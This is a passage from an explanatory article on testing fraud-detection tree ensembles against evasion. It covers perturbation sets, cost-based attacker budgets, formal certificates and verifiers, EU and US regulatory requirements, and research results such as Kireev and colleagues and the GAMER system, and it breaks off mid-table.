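# Robustness checks before deploying high-stakes machine learning models: what certificates and attacks establish

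## Fraud models, evasion and the decision to deploy

Robustness checks test how easily someone could change a trained machine learning model's decision by altering the input. Banks, card issuers and lenders have reason to run them because their models decide which payments go through and which applicants get credit, and some of the people who submit records want the model to be wrong. A formal verifier tries to prove that no alteration of a stated size changes the decision, while an attack searches for an alteration that does. The operator, the organisation that decides whether to deploy the model and answers for its errors, can run both before the model handles real payments.

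### From a transaction to a block or a pass

A fraud model receives each transaction as a row in a table. Each column, or feature, holds one fact, such as the amount, the type of card or the number of recent payments on the card. Software first converts the row to numbers. It replaces a category such as card type with a block of columns, one set to 1 and the rest to 0, so the table grows. *FraudBench* (Zeng, Bi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on financial models, reports that the online-payment dataset IEEE-CIS grows from 392 columns to 537.

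The model then computes a score. Many fraud models are tree ensembles, which add up the outputs of many decision trees. A decision tree makes a series of comparisons, such as whether the amount is above €500, that lead to a leaf. The number in that leaf is the tree's output. The invented model below has three small trees.

| Tree | Condition | Value if true | Value if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amount above €500 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
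| 2 | Amount above €350 and merchant new to this card | +0.8 | −0.6 |
| 3 | Card used abroad | +0.4 | −0.3 |

A payment of €620, made abroad to a new merchant, meets all three conditions and gets a total of 2.2. Boosted tree models commonly convert the total *s* into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + e^−s), which here gives 0.90. Real ensembles work the same way but with hundreds of trees.

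A score is not yet a decision. The operator picks a threshold, and the system blocks payments that score above it and passes the rest. Two errors are possible. The system can pass a fraud, which costs the operator or the merchant the money, or it can block an honest customer, which costs a sale, a phone call and some goodwill. Write L for the cost of a missed fraud and C for the cost of a false alarm. If the score p is a fair estimate of the chance of fraud, then passing the payment costs pL on average and blocking it costs (1 − p)C, so blocking is cheaper whenever

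p > C / (C + L).

With equal costs the threshold is 0.5. If a missed fraud costs three times as much as a false alarm, it falls to 0.25.

L is easier to find because fraud losses appear in a company's accounts. Card payment fraud cost $33.41 billion worldwide in 2024, according to Zeng and colleagues, who cite the figure. C is harder to estimate because a customer who switches to another card leaves little record of it. Some operators send transactions with middling scores to a human analyst, but nobody can afford to review every transaction by hand, so most decisions are left to the model.

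### Rare frauds and the popularity of trees

Fraud makes up a small share of card transactions. In CCFD, a widely used public dataset of 284,807 card transactions, 0.17% are fraudulent. In IEEE-CIS, which has 590,540 transactions, the share is 3.5%. Both are research datasets, and an operator's own fraud rate may be very different.

Accuracy is a misleading measure when fraud is rare. A model that passed every payment in CCFD would be right 99.83% of the time and would catch no fraud. Zeng and colleagues therefore judge models on recall, the share of frauds that the model flags, and precision, the share of flagged payments that are frauds. Precision depends heavily on how rare fraud is. For example, if a model flags 80% of frauds and wrongly flags 1% of honest payments, then among 100,000 payments at the CCFD rate, which include 170 frauds, it raises 136 correct alarms and about 998 false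 ones, a precision of 12%. At the IEEE-CIS rate, the same number of payments includes 3,500 frauds, and the model raises 2,800 correct alarms and 965 false ones, a precision of 74%.

An operator can make a fraud model harder to evade by lowering its alarm threshold, but where fraud is very rare, nearly all the additional alarms will be about honest customers.

Gradient-boosted tree ensembles remain a common choice in production fraud systems, even though neural networks now dominate work on images and text. A training program builds the trees one after another, so that each corrects the errors of those before it. XGBoost and LightGBM are the best-known software packages. Neural networks designed for tables do not consistently outperform these ensembles, as Zeng and colleagues note in their review of earlier work. Trees also work without rescaling the columns, because a comparison such as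 "amount above €500" works equally well on euros, counts and dates.

A tree ensemble's score changes in jumps, which is the important property for robustness testing. Cutting the €620 payment to €510 leaves the score unchanged, but cutting it to €500 lowers the score from 2.2 to 0.7. An attack that follows the slope of the score therefore has no slope to follow, and verification methods designed for neural networks do not carry over directly.

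### Evasion and the smallest change that works

Evasion means altering an input so that a trained model gives the decision the attacker wants. It differs from poisoning, in which the attacker corrupts the training data. The fraudster in the running example wants the €620 payment to pass, and might try a smaller amount or a merchant the card has paid before.

An analysis of evasion has to start by defining the perturbation set, which contains every altered version of an input that the attacker is assumed to be able to submit. The set is limited by a number called the budget, which can be a distance, a count of features or a sum of money. For a €620 payment, if only the amount can change and the budget is €100, the set contains every version of the payment between €520 and €720. In a realistic set, only mutable features vary, meaning those the attacker can influence, which excludes the bank's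 own records. Every record in the set must also be feasible, meaning it obeys the rules that real records obey. The cost of each change to a real attacker is a separate question.

A certificate is a proof that the model's decision is the same for every input in the perturbation set. A verifier is a program that searches for a certificate and returns "certified", "counterexample found" or "undecided". An attack only searches for an input in the set that changes the decision, so a failed attack does not prove that no such input exists. In the example, someone who tries €600, €550 and €400 and sees all three blocked still doesn't know whether €350 would be blocked.

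One quantity ties the two methods together. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, write it as r* and define it as the size of the smallest change that flips a correct decision:

r* = min ‖δ‖∞ subject to f(x + δ) ≠ y₀.

Here x is the original input, y₀ is its correct label, which the model f also gives, and δ is the list of changes to the features. ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single feature. Other ways of measuring the size of δ give other values of r*, but the logic stays the same.

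In the example, r* is easy to find by hand when only the amount can change and the threshold is 0.5. At €500, the total is 0.7 and the score is 0.67, so the system still blocks the payment. At €350, the second tree switches too, so the total falls to −0.7, the score falls to 0.33, and the payment passes. So r* is €270. At a threshold of 0.25, the system blocks the payment whatever the amount, so no finite r* exists unless the fraudster can change something else.

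Nobody can read r* off a real model with hundreds of trees, so operators work with bounds:

- A successful attack gives an upper bound. If the fraudster gets the payment through at €300, a change of €320 is enough, and r* is at most €320.
- A verifier gives a lower bound. If it certifies the payment for a budget of €200, no change of that size or smaller works, and r* is at least €200.

The smallest change that flips the decision is between €200 and €320. As Chen and colleagues point out, a verifier that can always determine whether any change within a given budget flips the decision can narrow this range by repeatedly halving it. It would test €260 next, find no evasion, and raise the lower bound to €260. Seven such tests shrink the €120 gap to less than €1. If the verifier sometimes returns "undecided", the operator still gets a valid lower bound, but it may be far below the true value.

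How far to trust a verifier's answers depends on two properties.

A sound verifier never certifies an input whose decision an attacker could change within the budget, so it would never certify the example payment for a budget of €300. A complete verifier, given enough time, always either certifies the input or finds a counterexample. For a budget of €300 it would eventually find one, such as the same payment at €350, and for a budget of €260 it would eventually certify the payment. A verifier that is sound but incomplete might return "undecided" for a budget of €260 even though no evasion exists within it.

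A proof is worth having only if the method behind it is sound, and *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (Urban and Miné, 2021) treats soundness as a requirement on every formal method. Designers more often give up completeness. For computer programs in general they have little choice, because Rice's theorem implies that no tool can decide automatically, for every program, whether it is correct. Tree ensembles are easier in principle, since they have finitely many combinations of leaves and a program could check them all. But checking them all can take too long, because a hundred trees with eight leaves each allow up to 8^100 combinations, a number with 91 digits. Urban and Miné also warn that some tools are sound only for arithmetic with exact real numbers, which is not the arithmetic that computers perform.

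Guarantees can also be local or global. A local guarantee covers only inputs near a given one, so a certificate for this €620 payment gives no information about a €900 payment on another card. A global guarantee covers all possible inputs. In the three-tree model, for example, raising the amount never lowers the score of any payment.

To judge a whole model, an operator has to add up local results over a test set. Verification researchers usually report verified accuracy, the share of test inputs for which the model is right and no change within the budget makes it wrong. On fraud data, this figure misleads even more than ordinary accuracy does. A model that passes every payment is perfectly robust because its answer never changes, and its verified accuracy on CCFD would be 99.83%. The useful figures count only frauds. Robust recall is the share of frauds that the model would still flag if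 each fraudster made the best alteration within the budget. Certified recall is the share of frauds that the model flags and for which the verifier also produces a certificate. With a sound verifier, certified recall cannot exceed robust recall.

### Who asks for robustness evidence

Aviation certification authorities accept mathematical proofs about software. Urban and Miné recount that the DO-178C standard made this possible in the 2010s, and that it emphasizes sound methods. The texts relevant to banks' models are much less strict. As of December 2026, neither the EU's AI Act nor US supervisory guidance requires or defines a formal certificate, and the international standard that covers formal methods is voluntary and concerns neural networks.

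The AI Act places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems, and Article 15 sets their requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. On the European Commission's *Article 15* page, the robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies, and suggests backups and fail-safe plans as remedies. The Act covers evasion under cybersecurity and calls for measures, "where appropriate", to prevent, detect and control attacks, including "adversarial examples or model evasion". This split can confuse engineers, who use "robustness" for both. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. find shortcomings in the provisions and try to connect the legal terms with those of machine learning research. Within that research, they distinguish adversarial robustness from robustness to natural shifts in the data.

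Article 15 of the EU AI Act does not specify a perturbation set, a perturbation budget or a passing score for robustness. It requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use, but does not require the same for robustness. Paragraph 2 leaves the measurement of robustness to benchmarks and methods whose development the Commission is to "encourage". This wording is unchanged on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15* page, which includes the new application dates.

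Those dates come from an amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). It postponed the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems tied to regulated products under Annex I have until 2 August 2028, so European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated on 21 October 2026, gives 2028 as the year of full effect. A system already in use on the starting date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A bank's obligations may depend on whether retraining a credit model on new data counts as a significant change, and the clause contains no test for that.

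Legislators amended the Act partly because technical standards were late. Harmonised standards turn duties like those in Article 15 into concrete engineering steps, and a provider that follows one is presumed to comply. They could in principle specify attack tests or certificates. How they are developed is in dispute, and on 27 November 2026 the EU's Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, called for more openness from the bodies that write them, in the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026). The amending regulation also points to another way to comply with the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A high-risk system does so if it meets the essential requirements of the EU's separate law on the cybersecurity of digital products, to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

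The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems may not apply to a payment-fraud model. Point 5(b) of *Annex III*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, classifies systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness as high-risk, "with the exception of AI systems used for the purpose of detecting financial fraud". A model that only screens card payments does not assess creditworthiness, so it would fall outside point 5(b) even without the exception. The exception matters for systems closer to lending, such as one that looks for forged loan applications. *Recital 58*, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, refers more narrowly to fraud detection systems "provided for by Union law".

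The Commission, too, reads the exception narrowly. Its draft guidelines, which the law firm DLA Piper (2026) summarised in June, require fraud detection to be the system's main intended purpose and exclude checks for money laundering from the exception (though these usually fall outside point 5(b) anyway, for the same reason as payment screening). A lender could therefore hardly avoid Article 15 by adding a few fraud signals to a credit score. The exception also covers only private finance. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies a system that flags possible fraud in applications for public benefits as high-risk, because a flag can delay or block someone's access to the money. Very different requirements can thus apply to two models with nearly identical trees, depending on how they are used.

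On 17 April 2026, the US Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced the guidance that had shaped model risk management at banks since 2011. The Federal Reserve published the new text in *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), and the OCC issued it to national banks in *Model Risk Management* (2026). The agencies also withdrew a 1997 document on examining credit-scoring models, according to Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

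The revised guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI that is neither generative nor agentic, so it applies to a tree ensemble used to detect fraud. It sets no enforceable standards, and the Federal Reserve and the other agencies say they will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. They may still act on unsafe practices resulting from poor management of model risk. Under the guidance, banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need forces an earlier start, the agencies suggest controls such as limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely.

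Validation in this sense consists of reviewing the model's design, comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and monitoring it after launch. The guidance does not mention adversarial inputs or robustness proofs. Comparing outputs with real outcomes is valuable, but it can reveal only frauds that people have already tried, and a new model may have weak points that no fraudster has yet had a reason to look for. A bank could choose to search for these weak points as part of "effective challenge", the guidance's term for critical review by independent experts.

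The international standards series ISO/IEC 24029 covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, a technical report from 2021, gives an overview of ways to assess robustness. Part 2, from 2023, sets out a methodology for using formal methods to prove robustness properties. Of the texts discussed here, Part 2 comes closest to describing what a certificate should establish. However, it is voluntary, and it does not cover the tree ensembles that many fraud teams use.

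An operator who wants a certificate before launch must therefore decide alone which features the certificate should assume an attacker may change, by how much, and at what price.

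## What an attacker can change, and at what cost

Every certificate and attack result assumes a particular perturbation set, the set of changes an attacker could make, so a mistake in that set affects every result based on it. Most robustness research limits the set by how far the altered record may be from the original. For fraud, it is often more realistic to limit the set by how much the changes would cost the attacker.

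### Distance budgets in real units

A distance combines changes in dollars, days and counts, so the features first need a common unit. The usual choice is the standard deviation, which measures how widely a feature's values spread around their average. Standardising a feature means subtracting the average from each value and dividing by the standard deviation. If payment amounts have a standard deviation of $250, a change of 0.1 in the standardised amount is $25.

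Three distances are in common use. For a list of changes δ, they are:

- L∞, the largest single change, max |δᵢ|
- L1, the sum of the changes, Σ |δᵢ|
- L2, the square root of the sum of their squares, √(Σ δᵢ²)

Suppose a fraudster lowers the amount by $75, which is 0.3 standard deviations, and shifts the payment time by 0.4 standard deviations. The change has an L∞ size of 0.4, an L1 size of 0.7 and an L2 size of 0.5. If the fraudster also changes ten other features by 0.4 each, the L∞ size is still 0.4, but the L1 size rises to 4.7 and the L2 size to 1.36. An L∞ budget limits the change to each feature separately, while L1 and L2 budgets limit the combined change across all features.

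*A Unified Framework for Adversarial Attack and Defense in Constrained Feature Space* (2021) reports a convention for choosing a distance measure: L∞ for continuous features, L1 for yes-or-no features and L2 for a mixture. The convention does not specify how large the distance budget should be. In experiments in *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (2025), the size of that budget drastically changed how robust a model appeared.

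None of these distances suits categorical features. A fraudster who switches to another type of card changes two of the columns that encode card type, one from 1 to 0 and the other from 0 to 1. A column that equals 1 for half of all payments has a standard deviation of 0.5, so switching it is a change of 2 standard deviations. For a card type used in only 1% of payments, the same switch is a change of about 10 standard deviations. The measured change is five times as large for the rarer card, though that card may be no harder to get. Under a budget of 0.1, the card type cannot change, so the certificate does not cover a fraudster who switches to another type of card.

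Another common unit is the feature's range, the gap between its smallest and largest values. Ben-Tov, Deutch and colleagues (2025) use it in *CaFA*, a system for attacking neural networks that classify tabular data. They let each ordered feature move by up to one thirtieth of its range. If payment amounts run from zero to $3,000, the limit is $100. A single $30,000 payment in the data would raise the limit to $1,000, even though the attacker is the same. Ben-Tov and colleagues also try to keep the number of altered features small, because an L∞ budget alone lets an attacker alter all of them.

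### Converting a certificate from one distance to another

A verifier may work with one distance while the operator worries about another. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper on the limits of certified robustness, give the exchange rate. With d features, a certificate of radius r in the Lp distance guarantees a radius in the Lq distance of only

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

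For an L2 certificate of 0.5 and 100 features, the guaranteed L∞ radius is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05. If every feature moves by 0.05, each contributes 0.0025 to the sum of squares, so the sum is 0.25 and its square root is 0.5, exactly the certified radius. If all the features moved any further, the record would leave the certified region. For the payment amount, the certificate protects against a $125 change when nothing else moves, but guarantees only $12.50 when all 100 features can move together.

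The table gives the guaranteed radius in each distance for a certificate of radius 0.5 and 100 features.

| Distance used by the verifier | Guaranteed L1 radius | Guaranteed L2 radius | Guaranteed L∞ radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| L2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| L∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An L∞ certificate keeps its radius in every column because it covers the largest region, which also makes it the hardest of the three to obtain. Converting an L2 certificate to L∞ shrinks the radius less when the attacker can change fewer features. If the attacker can change only four of the 100, the radius is divided by √4 instead of √100, so the L2 certificate guarantees an L∞ radius of 0.25, or $62.50 on the amount.

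Even with the right distance measure, a radius is hard to interpret on its own. Cullen and colleagues point out that a radius of 2 might include every other record in a dataset or none of them. An operator can find out which is the case by measuring the typical distance between its own records.

### Fields the attacker cannot touch and records that cannot exist

A mask is a list of the features that stay fixed. The operator writes it for the original fields, and the software applies it to the encoded columns, so fixing the card type fixes every column that represents it. In the loan data that Zeng and colleagues use, a borrower can influence the amount, stated income, purpose and term, but cannot edit credit-bureau records or the platform's internal fields. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a benchmark of neural networks for tabular data, similarly fixes the 19 features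 under the lender's control in its data on 1.2 million loans from Lending Club, an American lending platform.

A mask can freeze a feature that people are able to change, such as a credit score. Borrowers cannot edit their scores directly, but some raise them by paying to share the credit record of someone with a better one, a practice called piggybacking. Freezing the score in the mask amounts to assuming that no amount of money could change it.

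Feasibility rules then remove records that could not exist. Some rules concern single features: a count is a whole number, an amount is positive, and exactly one column in a card-type block equals 1. Others tie features together. On a loan with fixed payments, the monthly instalment follows from the principal P, the monthly interest rate i and the number of months n:

instalment = P × i / (1 − (1 + i)^−n).

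A borrower can change a loan's instalment only by changing its other terms. A $10,000 loan over 36 months at 1% a month has an instalment of $332.14. If the applicant asks for $9,000 instead, the instalment falls to $298.93, so a record with the new amount and the old instalment is not feasible. Simonetto and colleagues identified ten such relationships between features in the Lending Club data, seven of them non-linear. In their botnet data, an attacker can add network connections but cannot reduce their number. Similarly, the owner of a bank account can wait for it to get older but cannot make it younger.

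Writing such rules by hand takes time, so Ben-Tov and colleagues use database software to find them. The software looks for combinations of values that almost never occur in the training data. It accepts a rule even if up to 1% of the data breaks it, so that one malformed record doesn't make it reject a useful rule. This tolerance is a danger for certificates. If real payments occasionally break a rule, a fraudster can submit a payment that breaks it too, and a certificate that relied on the rule would not cover that payment. Before using a mined rule in a proof, an operator should know why it holds, for example because the payment software rejects anything else.

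The limit on an attacker's changes can also differ between features. Erdemir, Bickford and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness with Non-uniform Perturbations*, replaced a uniform limit with limits that reflect how the features depend on one another, and tested them on malware, credit risk and spam data. They found that models trained with these limits resisted realistic attacks better, and that the limits also improved certification results. An operator could likewise allow a large change in account age and none in a field that the bank fills in itself.

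### Prices instead of distances

Distance budgets became popular through research on images, where a small distance stands for a change that people would not notice. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that this makes sense for tabular data. They imagine a fraud detector with two inputs, the amount and the device. It is unclear whether a change from $200 to $201, or from an Android phone to an iPhone, counts as noticeable. Whether it does may not matter, because a fraudster who gets a $2,000 payment past the detector has succeeded however obvious the change. Early research on evasion used costs, and Kireev and colleagues return to them.

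In their cost-bounded objective, the attacker looks for a feasible record x′ that changes the decision and satisfies

c(x, x′) ≤ ε,

where c is the cost of turning the original record x into x′ and ε is a sum of money. The total is the sum of the costs of changing the individual features. Unlike a distance, c can put a price on a change of category, and it can charge more for raising a value than for lowering it.

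Kireev and colleagues drew up price lists for three datasets, based partly on prices on darknet markets. The table shows some of the assumed prices for two of them, IEEE-CIS and HomeCredit. HomeCredit contains about 300,000 applications for home loans.

| Dataset | Change | Assumed price |
|---|---|---|
| IEEE-CIS | Device type | $0.10 |
| IEEE-CIS | Email domain | $0.20 |
| IEEE-CIS | Card type | $20 |
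| HomeCredit | Day or hour of the application | $0.10 |
| HomeCredit | Each extra $1 of income | $1 |
| HomeCredit | A phone number | $10 |
| HomeCredit | Ownership of a car or a home | $100 |
| HomeCredit | Level of education | $1,000 |
| HomeCredit | One round of credit piggybacking | $10,000 |

With the last price, changes of different sizes can cost the same. Kireev and colleagues assume that each round of piggybacking moves a score halfway to the maximum of 1, so the cost of going from x to x′ is $10,000 × log₂((1 − x) / (1 − x′)). Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 takes one round and costs $10,000, as does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, which is a fifth of the change. They do not know how credit agencies compute scores and offer this formula only as an illustration.

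On IEEE-CIS, changing both the device and the email domain costs an attacker $0.30, and changing the card costs $20, so budgets of $1, $3 and $10 all allow the same changes. Kireev and colleagues attacked three models with a greedy search that changes one feature at a time. On average, the search evaded the model for 45% of correctly classified transactions at a budget of $10 and for 57% at $30, so $0.30 of changes was enough for most of the evasions.

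A verifier can also take an attacker's budget into account. Calzavara, Ferrara and Lucchese (2020), in *Certifying Decision Trees Against Evasion Attacks by Program Analysis*, describe an attacker by a list of rules and a total budget. Each rule specifies a feature, the values at which the rule applies, the range of changes it allows and how much of the budget each use consumes. The attacker can apply the rules repeatedly and in any order until the budget runs out.

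In one example, a small decision tree gives the label −1 to a record whose two features have the values 6 and 8. The label would become +1 if the first feature fell to 5. The attacker has two rules: one lowers the first feature by up to 1 and uses 5 units of budget, and the other raises the second feature by up to 1 and uses 4. With a budget of 10, the attacker can change the label by applying the first rule once. With a budget of 4, the attacker can only raise the second feature to at most 9, which leaves the label at −1, so a certificate exists for that budget. The smallest budget that allows evasion is 5, which plays the same role as r*, the smallest change that flips a decision.

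Calzavara and colleagues' program, TreeCert, is sound but incomplete. In cases small enough to check exactly, its upper bound on the error rate under attack was at most 0.02 above the true rate. These results are for decision trees, and the paper leaves the extension to ensembles for later work.

### Budgets that grow with the gain

A fixed budget treats a $15 fraud and a $2,000 fraud alike, though nobody would buy a $20 card to steal $15. In their utility-bounded objective, Kireev and colleagues assume that the attacker proceeds only if the gain g minus the cost reaches a desired profit τ. If altering the record does not change the gain, the condition becomes

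c(x, x′) ≤ g(x) − τ.

The budget now varies by payment. A fraudster who wants at least $50 of profit will spend up to $10 on a $60 payment and up to $1,950 on a $2,000 payment. At the IEEE-CIS prices, $10 covers a new email domain and a different device, and $1,950 covers any change on the list.

An attacker who changes the amount of a payment also changes their own gain, so the gain can no longer be assumed constant. Someone who cuts a payment from €620 to €350 to get it through gives up €270. If an operator counts that loss as a cost of the attack, the loss limits how far the amount can fall, and no separate limit on distance is needed.

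Kireev and colleagues' third dataset, TwitterBot, has more than 3,400 accounts belonging to people or bots. They attacked logistic regression (a weighted sum of the features), XGBoost and TabNet (a neural network for tables). On IEEE-CIS, the average profit per successful attack ranged from about $10 to $125, depending on the model. TabNet was the most profitable target, and the search found successful attacks for close to 100% of the test examples. The success rate against logistic regression was at least 50 percentage points lower, but that model classified only 62% of transactions correctly even without an attack.

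These profits are estimates for simulated attacks. They include the whole payment as gain and leave out expenses such as those of reselling stolen goods. On HomeCredit, Kireev and colleagues count the entire loan as gain and report an average profit between $400,000 and $600,000. The figures are more useful for comparing models than for predicting losses.

They then tried to defend the models with adversarial training, which trains a model on altered records as well as original ones. The method requires a score with a slope, so it suits TabNet but not XGBoost. Before training, the defender had to assume a budget for the attacker. When the assumed budget was large enough, attackers with a fixed budget made substantial profits only by spending more than that amount. When it was far too small, such as $10 against an attacker with $1,000, the attacker made a high profit.

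Overestimating the attacker's budget also hurt the defender. On IEEE-CIS, training for a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that blanking out every field the attacker could change would have worked better. On HomeCredit, training for a fixed budget gave little protection against profit-seeking attackers, and training for a $4,000 budget increased their profits in some settings. Training with a budget that grew with the attacker's gain worked better. Even when the defender tolerated profits of up to $1 million, it cut the attackers' success rate by 40% without affecting accuracy.

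Kireev and colleagues recommend the gain-based budget when the attacker's aims are unknown, but they say its weak point is that the defender must estimate the attacker's prices, budget and gains. Gain-based training still helped when they tested a gain that the attacker can change, but models trained to be more robust were no longer reliably harder to attack, which supports their caution. These results show what happens when a budget is wrong. They don't show how often a certificate would hold, because adversarial training gives no guarantee for any single payment.

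### How real fraudsters falsify payments

*Robust Fraud Transaction Detection*, by Tan, Zhao and colleagues, presented at a security conference in February 2026, is one of the few studies with data on what fraudsters actually do to get past a model. Three of the researchers work at Ant Group, the Chinese payments company, and the data come from a large online payment business that they do not name.

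They argue that real falsifications are often large because the features can vary so much. One feature is the number of days since an account was certified. A fraudster who wants an older account can keep one active for months or buy one that somebody else has aged. A newly registered account costs about $21 and one about six months old costs about $42, so another $21 moves the feature by about 180 days. If account age had a standard deviation of 400 days, that would be a change of 0.45 standard deviations, well outside a perturbation budget of 0.1. Cost still limits fraudsters, though, and over 60% of them stopped buying new accounts to falsify payments when accounts became more expensive.

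Tan and colleagues' system, GAMER, makes falsification less profitable by sometimes ignoring the falsified feature. It consists of two models. One uses all the features. The other uses each feature only with a certain probability, which is higher for features that are expensive to falsify:

probability of using a feature = min(1, cost of falsifying it / profit from falsifying it when the model uses it).

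At this probability, a fraudster's expected profit from falsifying the feature equals the cost. If the first model flags a payment, the system flags it. Otherwise, the system compares the two models' scores. A large gap suggests that someone has falsified the payment, so the system follows the second model.

In simulated attacks on IEEE-CIS, Tan and colleagues gave each feature a random price between 1 and 31 units and raised the fraudster's total budget from 20 to 100 units. They measured performance by F1, which combines precision and recall into a score between 0 and 1. The F1 of an undefended neural network fell from 0.74 to 0.42, while GAMER's fell from 0.79 to 0.67. Models trained with four kinds of adversarial training, with an L∞ limit of about 0.2, scored between 0.46 and 0.57 at the highest budget. GAMER had an advantage here because it was given the fraudster's exact prices.

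The more important test used real falsified payments between businesses. Of roughly 110,000 payments a day, 200 to 300 drew customer complaints, and Tan and colleagues counted these as fraud. They trained the models on payments from October and November 2022 and tested them on payments from 28 November 2022 to 28 January 2023. During the test period, from 1 January, fraudsters who had found flaws in the company's detection system falsified their payments to exploit them, and the company's loss rate doubled that month.

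To set the prices for GAMER, security experts sorted 302 features into three groups by how costly they were to falsify, priced one feature from each group and averaged their answers. Relative to a profit of $100 from a successful evasion, the prices were $81, $72.25 and $42.25, and GAMER used the features with probabilities of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.65, respectively.

Over the whole test period, GAMER raised the F1 score from 0.550 to 0.683 with TabNet and from 0.534 to 0.666 with LightGBM. Adversarial training, which defends against small changes, helped little against fraudsters who were making large ones. The best of the four adversarial training methods reached 0.583 with TabNet, and the other three scored below the undefended model. Tan and colleagues did not apply these methods to LightGBM, because it is a tree ensemble.

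The abstract reports an improvement of 67.5%, compared with about 24% in these figures. The 67.5% comes from a day-by-day comparison with LightGBM trained on all features. If it is an average of daily percentages, days when the ordinary model nearly failed would weigh heavily in it. The 24% is the safer figure for the period as a whole.

After deployment, the estimated cost to fraudsters rose by roughly 20%, and daily attack attempts fell by 10–20%. Tan and colleagues say attackers moved to other payment platforms, which helps the operator but may not reduce fraud overall. They do not explain how they separated the system's effect from other changes during that period, so the deployment figures are weaker evidence than the two-month test.

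### Certifying a larger set than necessary

No operator will know exactly what a fraudster pays to alter a record. But a certificate that the decision is the same for every record in a perturbation set also covers every smaller set inside it. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs. If every assumed price is at or below the real one, any alteration the attacker can afford is also affordable at the assumed prices, so the certificate covers it.

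An operator should be careful about averaging experts' price estimates. Suppose three experts price a six-month-old account at $30, $42 and $60, and the real price is $42. The average is $44, so a certificate for a $43 budget would exclude an account that the fraudster can afford. Using the lowest estimate, $30, would include it. Tan and colleagues could use averages because GAMER tolerates pricing errors. When they deliberately got the prices wrong by up to 300%, its F1 score fell by only 6.5% on average. A certificate doesn't tolerate such errors, because a single price set too high can exclude the alteration that works.

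The same reasoning applies to masks and feasibility rules. Leaving out a doubtful rule makes the set larger, so a certificate obtained without the rule remains valid with it. By contrast, an attack that ignores the rules may end at a record that could not exist, which is not evidence of a weakness. Simonetto and colleagues count attacks that end at such records as failed, and found that ignoring the rules makes models look more robust than they are.

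A larger set can also help when a verifier accepts only a separate limit for each feature. Suppose account age costs $3.50 a month, in line with the account prices above. A $50 budget then buys at most about 14 months, and the operator can work out a similar limit for every other mutable feature. Together these limits allow every alteration that costs $50 or less, but also many that cost more. With 20 mutable features, using every limit in full would cost $1,000. If the verifier finds a counterexample at that price, the operator still does not know whether one exists within the $50 budget.

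The larger the set of changes an attacker can make, the fewer payments will get a certificate. If the attacker can give the mutable features any values at all, a model whose every decision is certified must ignore those features. Kireev and colleagues measured the effect on accuracy by training and testing models with all the mutable features blanked out. Accuracy on TwitterBot barely changed, from 77.5% to 77.3%. On IEEE-CIS it fell from 75.5% to 68.5%, although only three features were blanked out. On HomeCredit, where 28 of 33 features were mutable, it fell from 68.0% to 55.6%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing.

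Payment fraudsters may normally be able to afford every change considered here. At the assumed IEEE-CIS prices, all three changes together cost $20.30, so a fraudster could profitably make any of them to get a larger payment through. The operator can still certify a single payment if its other features point strongly enough to fraud. With four card types, 60 email domains and two device types, for example, a payment has 480 possible versions, and the operator could run them all through the model.

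A certificate for a very large set can also mean that the model blocks too many payments. In the three-tree example, a system with a threshold of 0.25 blocks the €620 payment however the attacker changes the amount, but it also blocks every payment made abroad, including those of honest customers on holiday.

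## Certifying tree ensembles around a given transaction

Once an operator has decided which features an attacker can change and how far, a verifier must determine whether any allowed version of a fraudulent payment would pass. Testing every version is impractical because there are 40,001 possible amounts in cents from $700 to $1,100, and every other mutable feature multiplies that number. A tree ensemble makes the problem manageable because its score stays constant over large blocks of inputs.

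### Leaves as boxes

Each condition on the path to a leaf compares one feature with a threshold. Together, these conditions set a lower and an upper limit, possibly infinite, for every feature. The leaf therefore corresponds to a box in the input space, and every payment inside the box gets that leaf's output. A tree's boxes do not overlap, and together they cover every possible payment.

The invented tree below makes the decision on its own.

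| Leaf | Account age | Amount | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 days or less | $800 or less | pass |
| B | 30 days or less | above $800 | flag |
| C | over 30 days | $2,000 or less | pass |
| D | over 30 days | above $2,000 | flag |

A $900 payment from a 10-day-old account falls in leaf B. The fraudster can move it to leaf A by cutting the amount by $100, or to leaf C by waiting just over 20 days. If the standard deviations are $250 and 400 days, these are changes of 0.4 and 0.05 standard deviations. The smallest change that flips the decision, r*, is therefore 0.05.

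Chen and colleagues write the same calculation for any tree as

r* = min ‖ε(x, B)‖∞ over all leaves with a different decision.

Here B is the leaf's box, and ε(x, B) lists how far each feature of x has to move to enter it. Each condition changes only one limit of the box, so a program can update the distances as it moves down the tree, visiting every node once. The running time is therefore linear in the number of nodes.

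### Four trees and one fraud

For an ensemble, the verifier has to find the lowest total that an attacker can reach. In the next example, a positive total means fraud.

| Tree | Condition | Output if true | Output if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Account age 30 days or less | +1.0 | −0.8 |
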